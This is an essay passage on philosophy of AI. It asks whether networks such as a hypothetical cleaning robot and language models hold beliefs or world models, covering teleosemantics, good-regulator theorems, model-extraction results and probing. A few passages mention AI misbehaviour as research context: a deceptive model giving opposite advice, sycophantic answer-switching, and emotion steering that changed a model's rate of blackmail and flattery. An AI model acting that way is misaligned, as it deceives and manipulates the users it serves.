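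A model lacks uniformity if it marks truths about cities in one group of units and truths about numbers in another, where high activity means "false". Both marks can be accurate, coherent within their subject, and in use, but an engineer who has learned to read the mark for cities would still misread the one for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model tracks the truth in some sense but has no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity pragmatic because what counts as uniform depends on researchers' methods for decoding a network. This makes it the easiest of the four conditions to reject as a condition on belief, since better methods can help an engineer find out what a robot believes but can't give it new beliefs.

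The condition of use excludes a mark that is always right but ignored by the model, like the idle units in the reflex network. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An engineer pushes the mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the mark. They warn that such predictions are often much harder to make, because a deceptive model would use the same true belief to give the opposite advice.

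### Beliefs that change under pressure

All four conditions concern a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should be related over time. This matters because language models sometimes give up a correct answer when a user questions it. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital of Australia, then switch to "Sydney" when the user says "I don't think so". The switch alone may not show that the model never believed its first answer.

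*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains what that conclusion would require, using the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's account of belief. On this account, someone who believes A gives it a probability that stays above some threshold, at least one half, when they learn anything compatible with everything they believe. Suppose the threshold is one half, A is the answer "Canberra", and E is the user's doubt. If the model believes A and E is compatible with everything it believes, then P(A | E) > ½, so any contrary answer has a probability below ½ and the model cannot now believe "Sydney". But the doubt may have been incompatible with something else the model believed, for example that the user knows Australia well. Or the model may still believe "Canberra" and say "Sydney" to be agreeable. Experiments that record only the two answers don't rule out these possibilities.

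Researchers have also applied the conditions in cases where accuracy doesn't fit. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studies debates on questions that have no agreed answer, so it measures the models' prior beliefs by coherence and consistency, without accuracy. Leaving out accuracy weakens the measure. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a record of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. A consistent stance might therefore be a model's representation of somebody else's opinion.

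Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies the conditions to representations of emotions. The use condition has the best support, because changing these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery. The accuracy condition has no direct counterpart for emotions, since fear can be inappropriate but not false. Zare concludes that emotions need a standard of appropriateness instead.

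### How a job makes error possible

To check whether a state is accurate, we need to know what it is about. *Teleosemantics* is the view that this depends on the job that evolution, learning or training selected the state to do.

Any rock left outside gets wet when it rains, so a wet rock carries information about rain. Müller asks how a thermometer differs from a rock, and the natural answer is that the thermometer has a function, because someone made it to show the temperature. A thermometer that reads 30°C in the snow has therefore failed, while a rock that stays dry in the rain has not, because it has no function to fail at.

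Natural selection can also give something a job. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept animals alive, so their job is to pump, even though they also thump. A state in a frog's brain has the job of detecting prey because frogs with that state caught more flies. When the state makes the frog snap at a plastic pellet, it has failed at that job, but it still means the same thing.

Teleosemanticists disagree about how to describe the job. Dretske emphasises learning. A bird that falls ill after eating a bitter butterfly learns to avoid others, because an internal state that indicated that kind of butterfly now controls what it eats. If a harmless species with the same markings sets off the state, the bird makes a mistake. Ruth Millikan says a state's meaning depends on what must be true for the parts of the animal that use it to succeed in the normal way. The frog's digestive system needs food,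 so the frog's state means food, and responding to a pellet is an error. Karen Neander looks at what the state has the job of responding to. She says that the corresponding state in a toad represents small, dark, moving things, and on that reading responding to a moving pellet is not an error.

Nicholas Shea allows a job to come from evolution, learning or deliberate design, and requires the system to achieve the result across a range of circumstances. What the state represents then depends on which of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves that result. Shea's account helps with the cleaning robot, because its training and its designers' plans may give it different jobs.

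### What training selected in the cleaning robot

In training, the simulator scores each run, and a learning algorithm estimates how the score would change if each connection in the network were slightly stronger or weaker. It then adjusts every connection a little in the direction it estimates will raise the score. Suppose the activity of some units varies roughly with the table's position. Connections that let these units turn the wheels in time improve the score, so the algorithm strengthens them. After thousands of runs, part of the reason those connections exist is that the units carried information about what lay ahead.

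Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is selection of the kind teleosemantics needs. They note that mutations are random while a learning algorithm changes weights in the direction that reduces error, but they don't think this matters, since both processes distinguish doing a job well from doing it badly. Training is also more like how Dretske's bird learns than how frogs evolved, because the algorithm adjusts a single network, while natural selection works on a population.

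Training may have given the table state the function of tracking virtual tables, real tables or any obstacles. The following table shows whether the state would be correct on each reading if it became active in front of a virtual table, a wooden table and a laundry rack.

| Job of the state | Virtual table in training | Wooden table in the flat | Laundry rack in the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track virtual tables | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
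| Track real tables | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Track obstacles | Right | Right | Right |

One reason to think the robot's state represents virtual tables is that only virtual tables ever affected the score. On this reading, as on the gradual-change account, the robot has a false belief about the wooden table and doesn't know where it is. But the score never depended on a table's being virtual, since the simulator contained no other kind. It seems arbitrary to include in the content a difference that never affected learning.

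The designers' purpose suggests that the state represents real tables. They built the simulator with people's homes in mind, and probably copied the size and shape of its tables from actual furniture. On this reading, the engineers' remark can be true in the flat, and mistaking the rack for a table is an error. It also follows that the state was wrong every time it became active in training, which isn't absurd, since a dog trained with dummy ducks may learn to fetch real ones. A more serious problem is that the content now depends on people's plans. If the company had built the same network, with the same weights, for a computer game, its table state would have meant something else, so Harnad would say that the meaning still comes from outside the network.

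The score depended on collisions, so the training history best fits the content "obstacle" and supports the shared-content account. On this reading, the robot can know that there is an obstacle two metres from the window, but not that it is a table, and it makes no mistake about the laundry rack. It would make a mistake if it failed to notice a sheet of glass or avoided a shadow.

Engineers can therefore use training to affect what the state means. If they want it to be about tables, they can, for instance, reward the network for dusting under tables and for nudging laundry racks aside. A network that learned to do both would need to tell tables from laundry racks.

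### Swampman and a network without a history

If content depends on the past, two identical things can differ in what they believe. Donald Davidson tested this in 1987 with a story about himself. Lightning destroys him in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to go on writing his articles. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by his words because he never learned them. Teleosemanticists have a similar reason to deny that Swampman has beliefs, since his internal states have no history of being selected for a function.

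Many people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. He goes to the fridge, apparently because he thinks there is milk in it, and anyone who assumes he thinks so will predict his movements as well as they could have predicted Davidson's.

The same thing could in principle happen to a robot. Suppose that a fault fills an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match the map network's weights exactly. Engineers install it, and it steers round the table. If they change its record of the table's position, its path changes just as the map network's would. It meets Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions as well as the map network does, because none of them concerns the past. Among representationalists, those who require only the right causal role will therefore accept the accidental network's record as a representation, but teleosemanticists won't.

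(An ordinary copy isn't a Swampman. The physical robot has its weights because they earned a good score in the simulator, so it inherits the history along with the numbers.)

A teleosemanticist can reply that the history is meant to determine what counts as a mistake, not to help with prediction. If the accidental network stops in front of a laundry rack, nobody can tell from its weights whether it has mistaken the rack for a table. For the map network, the training history at least provides an answer. An engineer can predict the robot's path without knowing the history, but needs either a history or someone's purpose to judge whether the robot has made an error.

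On Shea's version, Swampman wouldn't lack beliefs for long, because he learns, and his successes would soon start to explain why he keeps behaving as he does. A network with frozen weights can't acquire functions by learning, but perhaps its owner could give it one by keeping it because it steers well.

### The vector grounding problem

Teleosemantics also offers a reply to Harnad's doubts about language models. These models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of the symbols that older programs used. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore use the name *vector grounding problem* for the question of whether anything inside a model trained only on text is about dogs or rainstorms, and not just about patterns in text. They don't claim that such a model understands anything or has a mind.

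They give two requirements. A state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for carrying it. They think language models can meet the first requirement indirectly. People see dogs and write about them, so the text carries information about actual dogs. We learn about quarks or ancient cities from books in a similarly indirect way.

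For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If this training rewards accurate answers, success depends on how things are in the world, and states that help the model answer correctly persist because of the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more cautiously that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board because tracking it improves the predictions.

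On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Connecting an already trained language model to a robot does not by itself give the model's states new content. By the same reasoning, attaching a real camera to the cleaning robot would not give its table state new content. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that recent robots such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of bodily movement, are more interesting. Their training selects some internal states because those states help the robot act successfully.

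Harnad replies that grounding requires the ability to recognise and handle things. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the kind of grounding that matters is the kind that connects a representation with things in the world, but maintains that the problem is still unsolved. A more general objection is that the meaning still comes from people. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on a summary of the argument, writes that humans produce the text, set the targets and interpret the results, so training shows only that a model's states correlate with the world.

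This objection rules out too much if it excludes any state whose job was given to it by people. A handler chooses which smells a sniffer dog is rewarded for detecting, but that is different from interpreting the dog's state. Once the dog has learned to detect explosives, its state is about explosives whether or not the handler is watching.

A greater worry is that fine-tuning often rewards what people approve of. Herrmann and Levinstein say that it makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Suppose that most of the people who rate a model's answers wrongly think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training will then favour a state that tracks the raters' opinions over one that tracks the truth. Where the raters are right, both states do equally well, so the history of selection doesn't favour either. The choice between these states is like the one between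 virtual and real tables, with opinions in place of the simulator's file. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is strongest where someone checks the answers against the facts, for example by running a program the model wrote. They also accept that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts, and "what a rater would accept" could be one such content.

### Strong evidence for representations, weaker evidence for dispositions

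A grounded state may still not be a belief, because a belief also has to guide action in a stable way. Goldstein and Levinstein assess whether language models have internal representations separately from whether those representations guide action in this way. For the first question, they ask whether the models have states that carry information about the world, affect what the models produce, support ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through selection. They find good evidence for each and conclude that the models have robust internal representations.

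Some of that evidence comes from the models' behaviour. For structure, they cite a study in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked where the 1 was. After seeing only examples from the north and east, it could also answer for the south and west, and it adapted when Patel and Pavlick rotated all the directions. Its success after the rotation makes it unlikely that it had memorised the answers. But Patel and Pavlick looked only at what it wrote, so a representationalist should count this as evidence from behaviour. The studies in which researchers change internal states and observe the output support the conclusion more directly.

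Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have stable dispositions to act. Programs that use a language model to write software can now break a task into steps, test their work and revise a plan when it fails, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires. But they note that the user sets the goal, that each session starts afresh, and that the behaviour may come from a patchwork of tendencies with no unified goal. The third point is harder to dismiss than the other two. The first is weak, since employees also take their goals from other people and have beliefs about how to achieve them. The second doesn't apply to every system, because some now have an external memory.

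They think instability may be the most serious threat. Rewording a question slightly can change what a model does, and a representation that guides action under one wording but not another is a weak candidate for a belief. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own short-lived beliefs. If so, testers who find a belief in one conversation learn little about the next, and even less about the model in ordinary use. The second is that the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it doesn't believe. To confirm the second reply, researchers would have to find the state that holds the belief and show that it stayed the same while the answer changed.

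## What theorems about successful agents prove

If nothing could succeed at a task without a model of its surroundings, an engineer could infer the model from the success without looking inside the system. Researchers have proved several theorems resembling this premise. The theorems use different definitions of "success" and "model", and the best-known one proves much less than its title suggests.

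### Conant and Ashby's regulators

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby used "regulator" for anything that counters disturbances, such as an airport control tower or a hunter who adjusts his aim as a pheasant flies past. They concluded that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently, and that engineers no longer had to worry that building a model wasted time.

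Their proof covers a simpler situation. A system is in one of several states s, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds with an action r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. A regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

Entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary, so a hunter who misses every pheasant is as successful by this measure as one who hits them all.

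Suppose a regulator has minimized the entropy of outcomes but sometimes responds to the same state with one action and sometimes with another. If the two actions led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction made the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy further. The entropy is already at its minimum, so both actions must lead to the same outcome, and the regulator could drop one of them without doing any worse. It would then follow a rule h that assigns a single action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

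That is a very weak notion of a model. A gardener might keep a cactus dry by leaving an umbrella open over it all year. The rule assigns "open" to both rain and sunshine, so the umbrella counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could tell from it whether it was raining. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule h may assign the same action to every state. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators follow no such rule, and call them unnecessarily complex.

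John Wentworth's blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) restates the proven result, which is that any optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then chooses its action based on that state. But the list robot is also equivalent to the map network, even though the robot never works out where the table is. Wentworth proposes an extra condition that would require the regulator to build an internal model.

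### Beliefs from a forward-closed set

Artificial-life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which casts doubt on the claim that every good regulator needs one. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) preserve this claim by redefining what it means to have a model. On their definition, an agent has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently as sensor readings come in.

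They describe the agent and its environment as two connected machines. The agent has a set X of internal states. In state x it takes the action r(x), and when it receives a sensor reading i it moves to the state u(x, i). The environment has a set Y of states. If it is in state y and the agent takes action a, it moves to a new state y′ and produces a reading i, which we can write as e(y, a) = (y′, i). Together, the two states at one moment determine the two states at the next:

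(x, y) → (u(x, i), y′), where (y′, i) = e(y, r(x))

The observer then chooses a *good set* G, containing the pairs (x, y) that count as success. These might be the pairs in which a thermostat's room is at a comfortable temperature, or those in which an animal's body is warm enough, whatever the weather. A set R of pairs is *forward-closed* if every pair in R leads to another pair in R. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty, forward-closed set R. An agent that starts in R then never leaves G.

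From R the observer can read off a *belief map*:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

ψ(x) is the set of all environment states that occur together with x in R. The observer takes the agent in state x to believe that the environment is in one of these states. If there is only one, the agent is certain, and if ψ(x) contains all of Y, the agent cannot rule out any state.

Beliefs should also follow the evidence. Suppose a person knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a, and gets the reading i. She can now rule out every new state except those in

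update(B, a, i) = {y′ : (y′, i) = e(y, a) for some y in B}

Virgo and colleagues call a belief map *consistent* if the agent's next belief always includes everything that such a person couldn't rule out:

update(ψ(x), r(x), i) ⊆ ψ(u(x, i))

The next belief can include more than that, because an agent may forget what it no longer needs.

The map that comes from R always passes this test. If y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R. Since R is forward-closed, the next pair (u(x, i), y′) is also in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, i)). This holds for every y in ψ(x), so the whole update lies inside the next belief. The argument also works in reverse, from a consistent belief map to a forward-closed set.

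Goals work in the same way. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states that count as good when the agent is in state x. Then R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, which means that the agent always believes its goal is being met. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and as satisfying its goals according to those beliefs.

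### A thermostat in two rooms

Suppose a thermostat controls a room with four possible temperatures, 1 to 4, of which 2 and 3 are good. At each step, the temperature rises by 1 if the heating is on and falls by 1 if it is off, but always stays within this range. A sensor then reads the new temperature as "low" for 1 or 2 and "high" for 3 or 4. A low reading puts the thermostat in state H, in which it turns the heating on, and a high reading puts it in state O, in which it leaves the heating off.

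If the thermostat is in H at temperature 2, the room warms to 3, the reading is high, and the thermostat switches to O. The room then cools to 2, the reading is low, and the thermostat switches back to H. So R = {(H, 2), (O, 3)} is forward-closed and stays within the good temperatures. The belief map is ψ(H) = {2} and ψ(O) = {3}. It assigns state H the belief that the temperature is exactly 2, although the sensor gives the same reading at 1 and 2. The extra precision comes from the observer, who knows how the room behaves.

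Another observer might prefer the set {(H, 1), (H, 2), (O, 3), (O, 4)}, which is also forward-closed. On that interpretation, the thermostat believes only that the temperature is 1 or 2 when it heats and 3 or 4 when it is off. This interpretation sounds more natural, but the set includes bad temperatures, so the thermostat does not believe that its goal is being met.

Now someone moves the thermostat to a smaller room, where the same heater adds 2 instead of 1, up to the limit of 4. Heating from 2 takes the room to 4, which is too hot. In fact, wherever the thermostat starts, it ends up repeating the temperatures 2, 4 and 3, so this room has no regulating set. But the definition of a consistent belief map mentions only the agent and the model that the observer attributes to it. It doesn't mention the actual room. The old map therefore remains consistent with the old room as the model, and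 an observer may say that the thermostat still believes it is in the old room:

| Thermostat's state | Actual temperature | Attributed belief | Reading the old room would give next | Reading it gets next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 2 | High | High |
| O | 4 | 3 | Low | High |
| O | 3 | 3 | Low | Low |

The belief in the second row is false, and the belief in the third row is true only by luck. In the old room, a thermostat that switched off at 3 could never have got another high reading, so the set of states compatible with that reading is empty. The empty set is contained in every belief, so the consistency condition doesn't limit what the thermostat believes next. The thermostat therefore doesn't know that the temperature is 3.

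A second observer could instead use the small room as the model, with the forward-closed set {(H, 2), (O, 3), (O, 4)}. The thermostat then has no false beliefs. In state O it correctly believes the temperature is 3 or 4, so it is aware the room may be too hot.

The wiring and the temperatures are the same on both interpretations. Virgo and colleagues say that which interpretation is correct is at most a question about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended. If the manufacturer built the thermostat for the larger room, that is a reason to prefer the first observer's description. Teleosemanticists likewise use a state's history to choose between interpretations.

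### The doorstop, and why these beliefs are cheap

A doorstop has one state, ∗, and no sensor. If it keeps a door open, there is a forward-closed set of good states of the door, and ψ(∗) is that set. The doorstop therefore believes that the door is in a state from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence, but they call the model trivial because the belief never changes, and they don't recommend taking it seriously.

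The theorem makes beliefs easy to attribute because ψ is only R sorted by the agent's internal states. Once an observer has described the environment and found R, attributing the beliefs requires no further evidence about the agent. The beliefs may be very detailed, because all the detail can come from the environment. If the door is in a busy building, ψ(∗) may contain facts about draughts, hinges and visitors, none of which the doorstop registers.

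The cleaning robot qualifies as having beliefs just as easily. The route, reflex and map networks never hit anything in an undisturbed flat, so the theorem applies to all three. It therefore can't support the engineers' claim that one of them knows where the table is.

A non-triviality condition would require the attributed belief to vary with the agent's state and change in response to what the agent senses. The doorstop fails this condition, and the thermostat barely passes because an agent with two internal states can have at most two different beliefs. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. They say the detective is much more "intertwined" with the environment, but leave for later work how much intertwining is enough.

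The requirement would also have to specify what the belief is about. The route network's state changes as it moves along its path, so its attributed belief about its own position changes at every step. But in every state its attributed belief about the table is that the table is in its usual place, so this belief is trivial, like a doorstop's. The map network's belief about the table is not trivial, because the network updates its record when it sees the table. The list robot's belief about the table is also non-trivial, because the images it has stored depend on where it has seen the table. Requiring non-trivial beliefs therefore brings the theorem closer to what the engineers mean, but the theorem still doesn't require a single record with many uses.

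### The free energy principle

A similar dispute concerns the *free energy principle* of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Roughly, the principle is that if a system keeps itself distinct from its surroundings over time, we can describe its internal states as encoding probabilistic beliefs about them. We can also describe the system as minimising free energy, a quantity that is high when its sensory input is improbable according to those beliefs. Friston, whom Richens and colleagues quote, has written that an agent is a model of its world rather than having one.

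Some versions of the principle contain a "synchronisation map" from internal states to the outside world. Virgo and colleagues compare this map with ψ. It arises from a stationary state of the whole system, much as ψ arises from a forward-closed set. Their theorem came partly from trying to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from one of these versions, but they don't know whether the two results are precisely related.

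The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish between a system that uses a model and a scientist who models the system. When two pendulum clocks on the same wall fall into step, a physicist can work out the position of one pendulum from the position of the other. The physicist has a model, but the clocks don't use one. The map network, by contrast, does use its record of the table when it plans a path. A proof that a physicist can always describe a system in terms of beliefs therefore doesn't show that the system uses them. Virgo and colleagues avoid this confusion by stating that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, an approach they take from Dennett.

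### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the agent's success. They show that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain an accurate model of the environment it is actually in. The result doesn't apply to a doorstop, because a doorstop can achieve hardly any goals.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" for many kinds of systems, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the environment moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s.

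The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions and can always see which state the environment is in. It takes a goal as input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*. A goal can also be a set of alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. Finally, the theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate relative to a perfect agent.

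The extraction procedure asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose there is a raised strip in the doorway between the hall and the kitchen, and the cleaning robot gets over it on 70% of attempts. Someone gives the robot this goal: either beep first and then make ten attempts, of which at most k succeed, or flash a light first and then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed. The robot can't influence how many attempts succeed. All it can do is choose the likelier option, and it reveals that choice by beeping or flashing:

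| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Flash |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Beep |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 7, so the estimated probability is 7/10, which is exactly right in this case. A robot with a failure rate of 10% has to switch at the same point. With a failure rate of 40%, it could still flash at k = 7 and switch only at k = 8, and the estimate would be 0.8. The robot's first action reveals its choice, so nobody needs to look inside it or run any attempts at the doorway. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

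Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, since each attempt involves two sub-goals and the beep or flash adds one more. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most 0.15. With a thousand attempts it is at most 0.015. Even if the robot achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate, a thousand attempts would give the probability to within 0.05. An agent that can handle very long sequences of sub-goals must therefore carry accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

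### What the extracted model leaves out

The bound is much less useful for rare events. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of falling each time it passes the top of the stairs. With ten attempts and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.033, more than three times the probability itself. The procedure would estimate zero both for a perfect robot and for one whose choices ignored falling. Richens and colleagues say that agents with limited depth or a nonzero failure rate need not learn low-probability transitions, which may include the ones a safety engineer cares about most.

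The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. For n = 1 the bound is useless, and a second theorem shows that no better procedure exists. An agent whose goals all require a result immediately after its first action can choose perfectly and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Brooks's reflex-based robot Allen also seems to fall outside the theorem, because nobody could give it arbitrary sequences of sub-goals.

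The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model is encoded in the *policy*, the rule that determines which action the agent takes. If engineers extended the list robot's list to cover every goal of depth 21, the robot would beep and flash at the right points, and the procedure would extract an accurate model from it. The list would contain information about the strip in the doorway, since it would be different if the strip were higher. But the robot would have no state that both stood for the chance of getting over the strip and affected all its choices. A representationalist should therefore not count the theorem as a proof of representation. An interpretationist can be happier with it, because it gives a precise way to attribute beliefs from behaviour and leaves little freedom to adjust them afterwards.

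It also matters whether the extracted model is the agent's own. Richens and colleagues aim to recover how the environment really works, and the agent's success guarantees that the estimate is right. Suppose the robot learned in a simulator where it got over the strip 70% of the time, but the real strip is higher and it succeeds only 40% of the time. If the policy hasn't changed, the robot still flashes at k = 6, betting on more than six successes, which now happens only 5% of the time. The robot then meets the assumption about failure rates only if δ is very large, so the theorem implies almost nothing about it.

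Richens and colleagues offer a second version for such cases. They assume that the agent does well according to its own model, and the same procedure then returns that model. For the robot, it gives 0.7, so an observer can say that the robot has a false belief about the doorway. This claim is better supported than the claim that the thermostat has a false belief, because the observer has to find that the robot switches at the same point as a robot with that belief would. But the second version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, so it cannot prove that the agent has one.

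### Later extensions and limits

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that its failure rate is below one half, and it needn't see the true state of the environment. Surprisingly, the second extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that for the goals in the proof, moving at random is as good as any other strategy, because the agent has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state. Only the first choice, between the two bets, requires intelligence.

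That choice still requires the agent to have the right probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes shows that this reference to true states is essential. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, a perfect agent needs to know nothing about how its environment works. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false. Both points matter for a robot with a camera. Engineers may say "get into the kitchen", but during training the network might have learned only to get camera images that look like a kitchen.

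Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master only goals with two alternatives. The original theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given depth, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. There are far fewer goals with only two alternatives. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only n of the goals for each transition.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), including Richens, start from what an agent expects rather than what it does. Many agents store *Q-values*, which estimate how much future reward will follow from taking an action in a state. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* examines when these values determine the transition probabilities. A single goal may not be enough. In a maze with one exit, a square's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so you can't tell from the values which of two equally distant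 squares a step leads to. Adding goals in other places distinguishes the squares, just as distances from several landmarks fix a position on a map.

Their extraction method starts from the researcher's own guess P₀ about the probabilities and adjusts it until it fits the Q-values. For a finite environment and a fixed policy, it ends at

P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here M contains the reward and discounted future value of each possible next state for each goal, M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse that every matrix has), and I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from the agent and the second from the researcher's guess. If the goals are varied enough, M⁺M equals I and the second term is zero. Otherwise, part of the "agent's model" comes from the researcher's guess. This part has a definite size, unlike the observer's contribution in the theorem of Virgo and colleagues.

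Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a small world called FourRooms with one goal when moves were fully predictable, four when there was wind, and twenty when there was random teleporting. They also trained an agent to control a simulated arm, Reacher, with only four position goals. They then extracted its model and trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds of rotation. This is better evidence than a fit to known behaviour, because the original agent had never been trained on goals about speed. It shows that the Q-values contained the information needed for those goals, though not that the original agent could have used it.

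*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption of uniform competence. It proves that if a deterministic agent looks only at the current state and is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a goal of some depth on which the agent does worse than that rate allows. For example, if an agent's chosen action works 99% as often as the best one, and the agent has to repeat it for a hundred sub-goals, it has only 37% of the best agent's chance of success. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which fixes a maximum depth, but it means that we can't make the error as small as we like by giving such an agent ever longer goals.

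An agent that fills in web forms may have an accurate model of logging in and a completely wrong model of pages it never needs. Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. When failure rates are small, the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### Whether any real system meets the assumptions

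None of these papers identifies a deployed system that meets the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, and their own test agent didn't meet them either. They trained it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agent failed completely at some goals, so no failure rate below 1 held across all goals and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked well, with a low average error that shrank with depth at about the rate they would expect from the theorem. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result from one small artificial environment, and it doesn't extend the theorem's guarantee to a household robot.

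The systems closest to meeting the assumptions are programs trained to follow arbitrary instructions in the temporal logic that Richens and colleagues use to define goals. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting models from such programs as future work. A robot in a flat is further from the assumptions because it sees only part of its surroundings, and the probabilities change as people move the furniture and its wheels wear down. A language model that controls a computer has the same difficulties, and it also has no fixed list of states from which an engineer could construct the goals.

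Even if a robot did meet the assumptions, it would be hard to find out. The failure rate compares the robot with the best possible agent, and engineers can't calculate how well that agent would do unless they already know the transition probabilities. In the simulator they can look them up. Lu and colleagues' procedure has a similar limitation, because it checks the agent's choices against the true probability of a transition, which engineers must supply. They could measure that probability in the real flat by driving the robot at the strip in the doorway a few hundred times, then check whether its choices between bets fit the measurement. But a good result for the doorway would not be evidence about the stairs.

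## Whether internal measurements can separate representation from fit

A robot's choices between bets can reveal what information its policy contains, but they can't show whether an internal state stands for the table and guides the steering. To find that out, engineers have to measure activity inside the control network while the robot drives.

### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe. The engineers run the robot in the simulator many times. At each moment they save the activity of one layer of the network, a list x of perhaps 500 numbers, along with the table's true position y, which they copy from the simulator's file. They then look for weights W and b that bring the formula

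ŷ = Wx + b

as close as possible to y on most of the runs, and check the formula on runs they held back. The control network itself doesn't change. This probe is *linear*, because it only multiplies the activities by fixed weights and adds them up. A *nonlinear* probe is a small neural network of its own and can also read information that is stored in a more complicated form.

An accurate probe shows that the table's position can be worked out from the network's activity, which may not mean much. Even an untrained network with random weights passes on some of the camera's information, so the probe has to do clearly better on the trained network. A large probe may also learn the answers by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. The engineers could give every layout of the flat a random number and train an identical probe to predict that number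 from the activity. If the second probe succeeds, a probe of this kind can memorise arbitrary answers, and the first probe's success with the table is weak evidence about the network.

A probe that passes both checks may still be reading information that the network does not use, as it would with the reflex network's idle units. For example, a camera image contains the table's colour, and traces of that colour may survive through several layers because nothing in training removed them. The engineers can use an intervention to test whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. They change the network's activity so that the probe reads a table half a metre further left, leave the camera image unchanged, and watch whether the robot steers as it would for a table there. They should also try equally large changes in random directions, because any big disturbance might make the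 robot swerve.

### Reading and editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known test case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap a row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, which keep changing.

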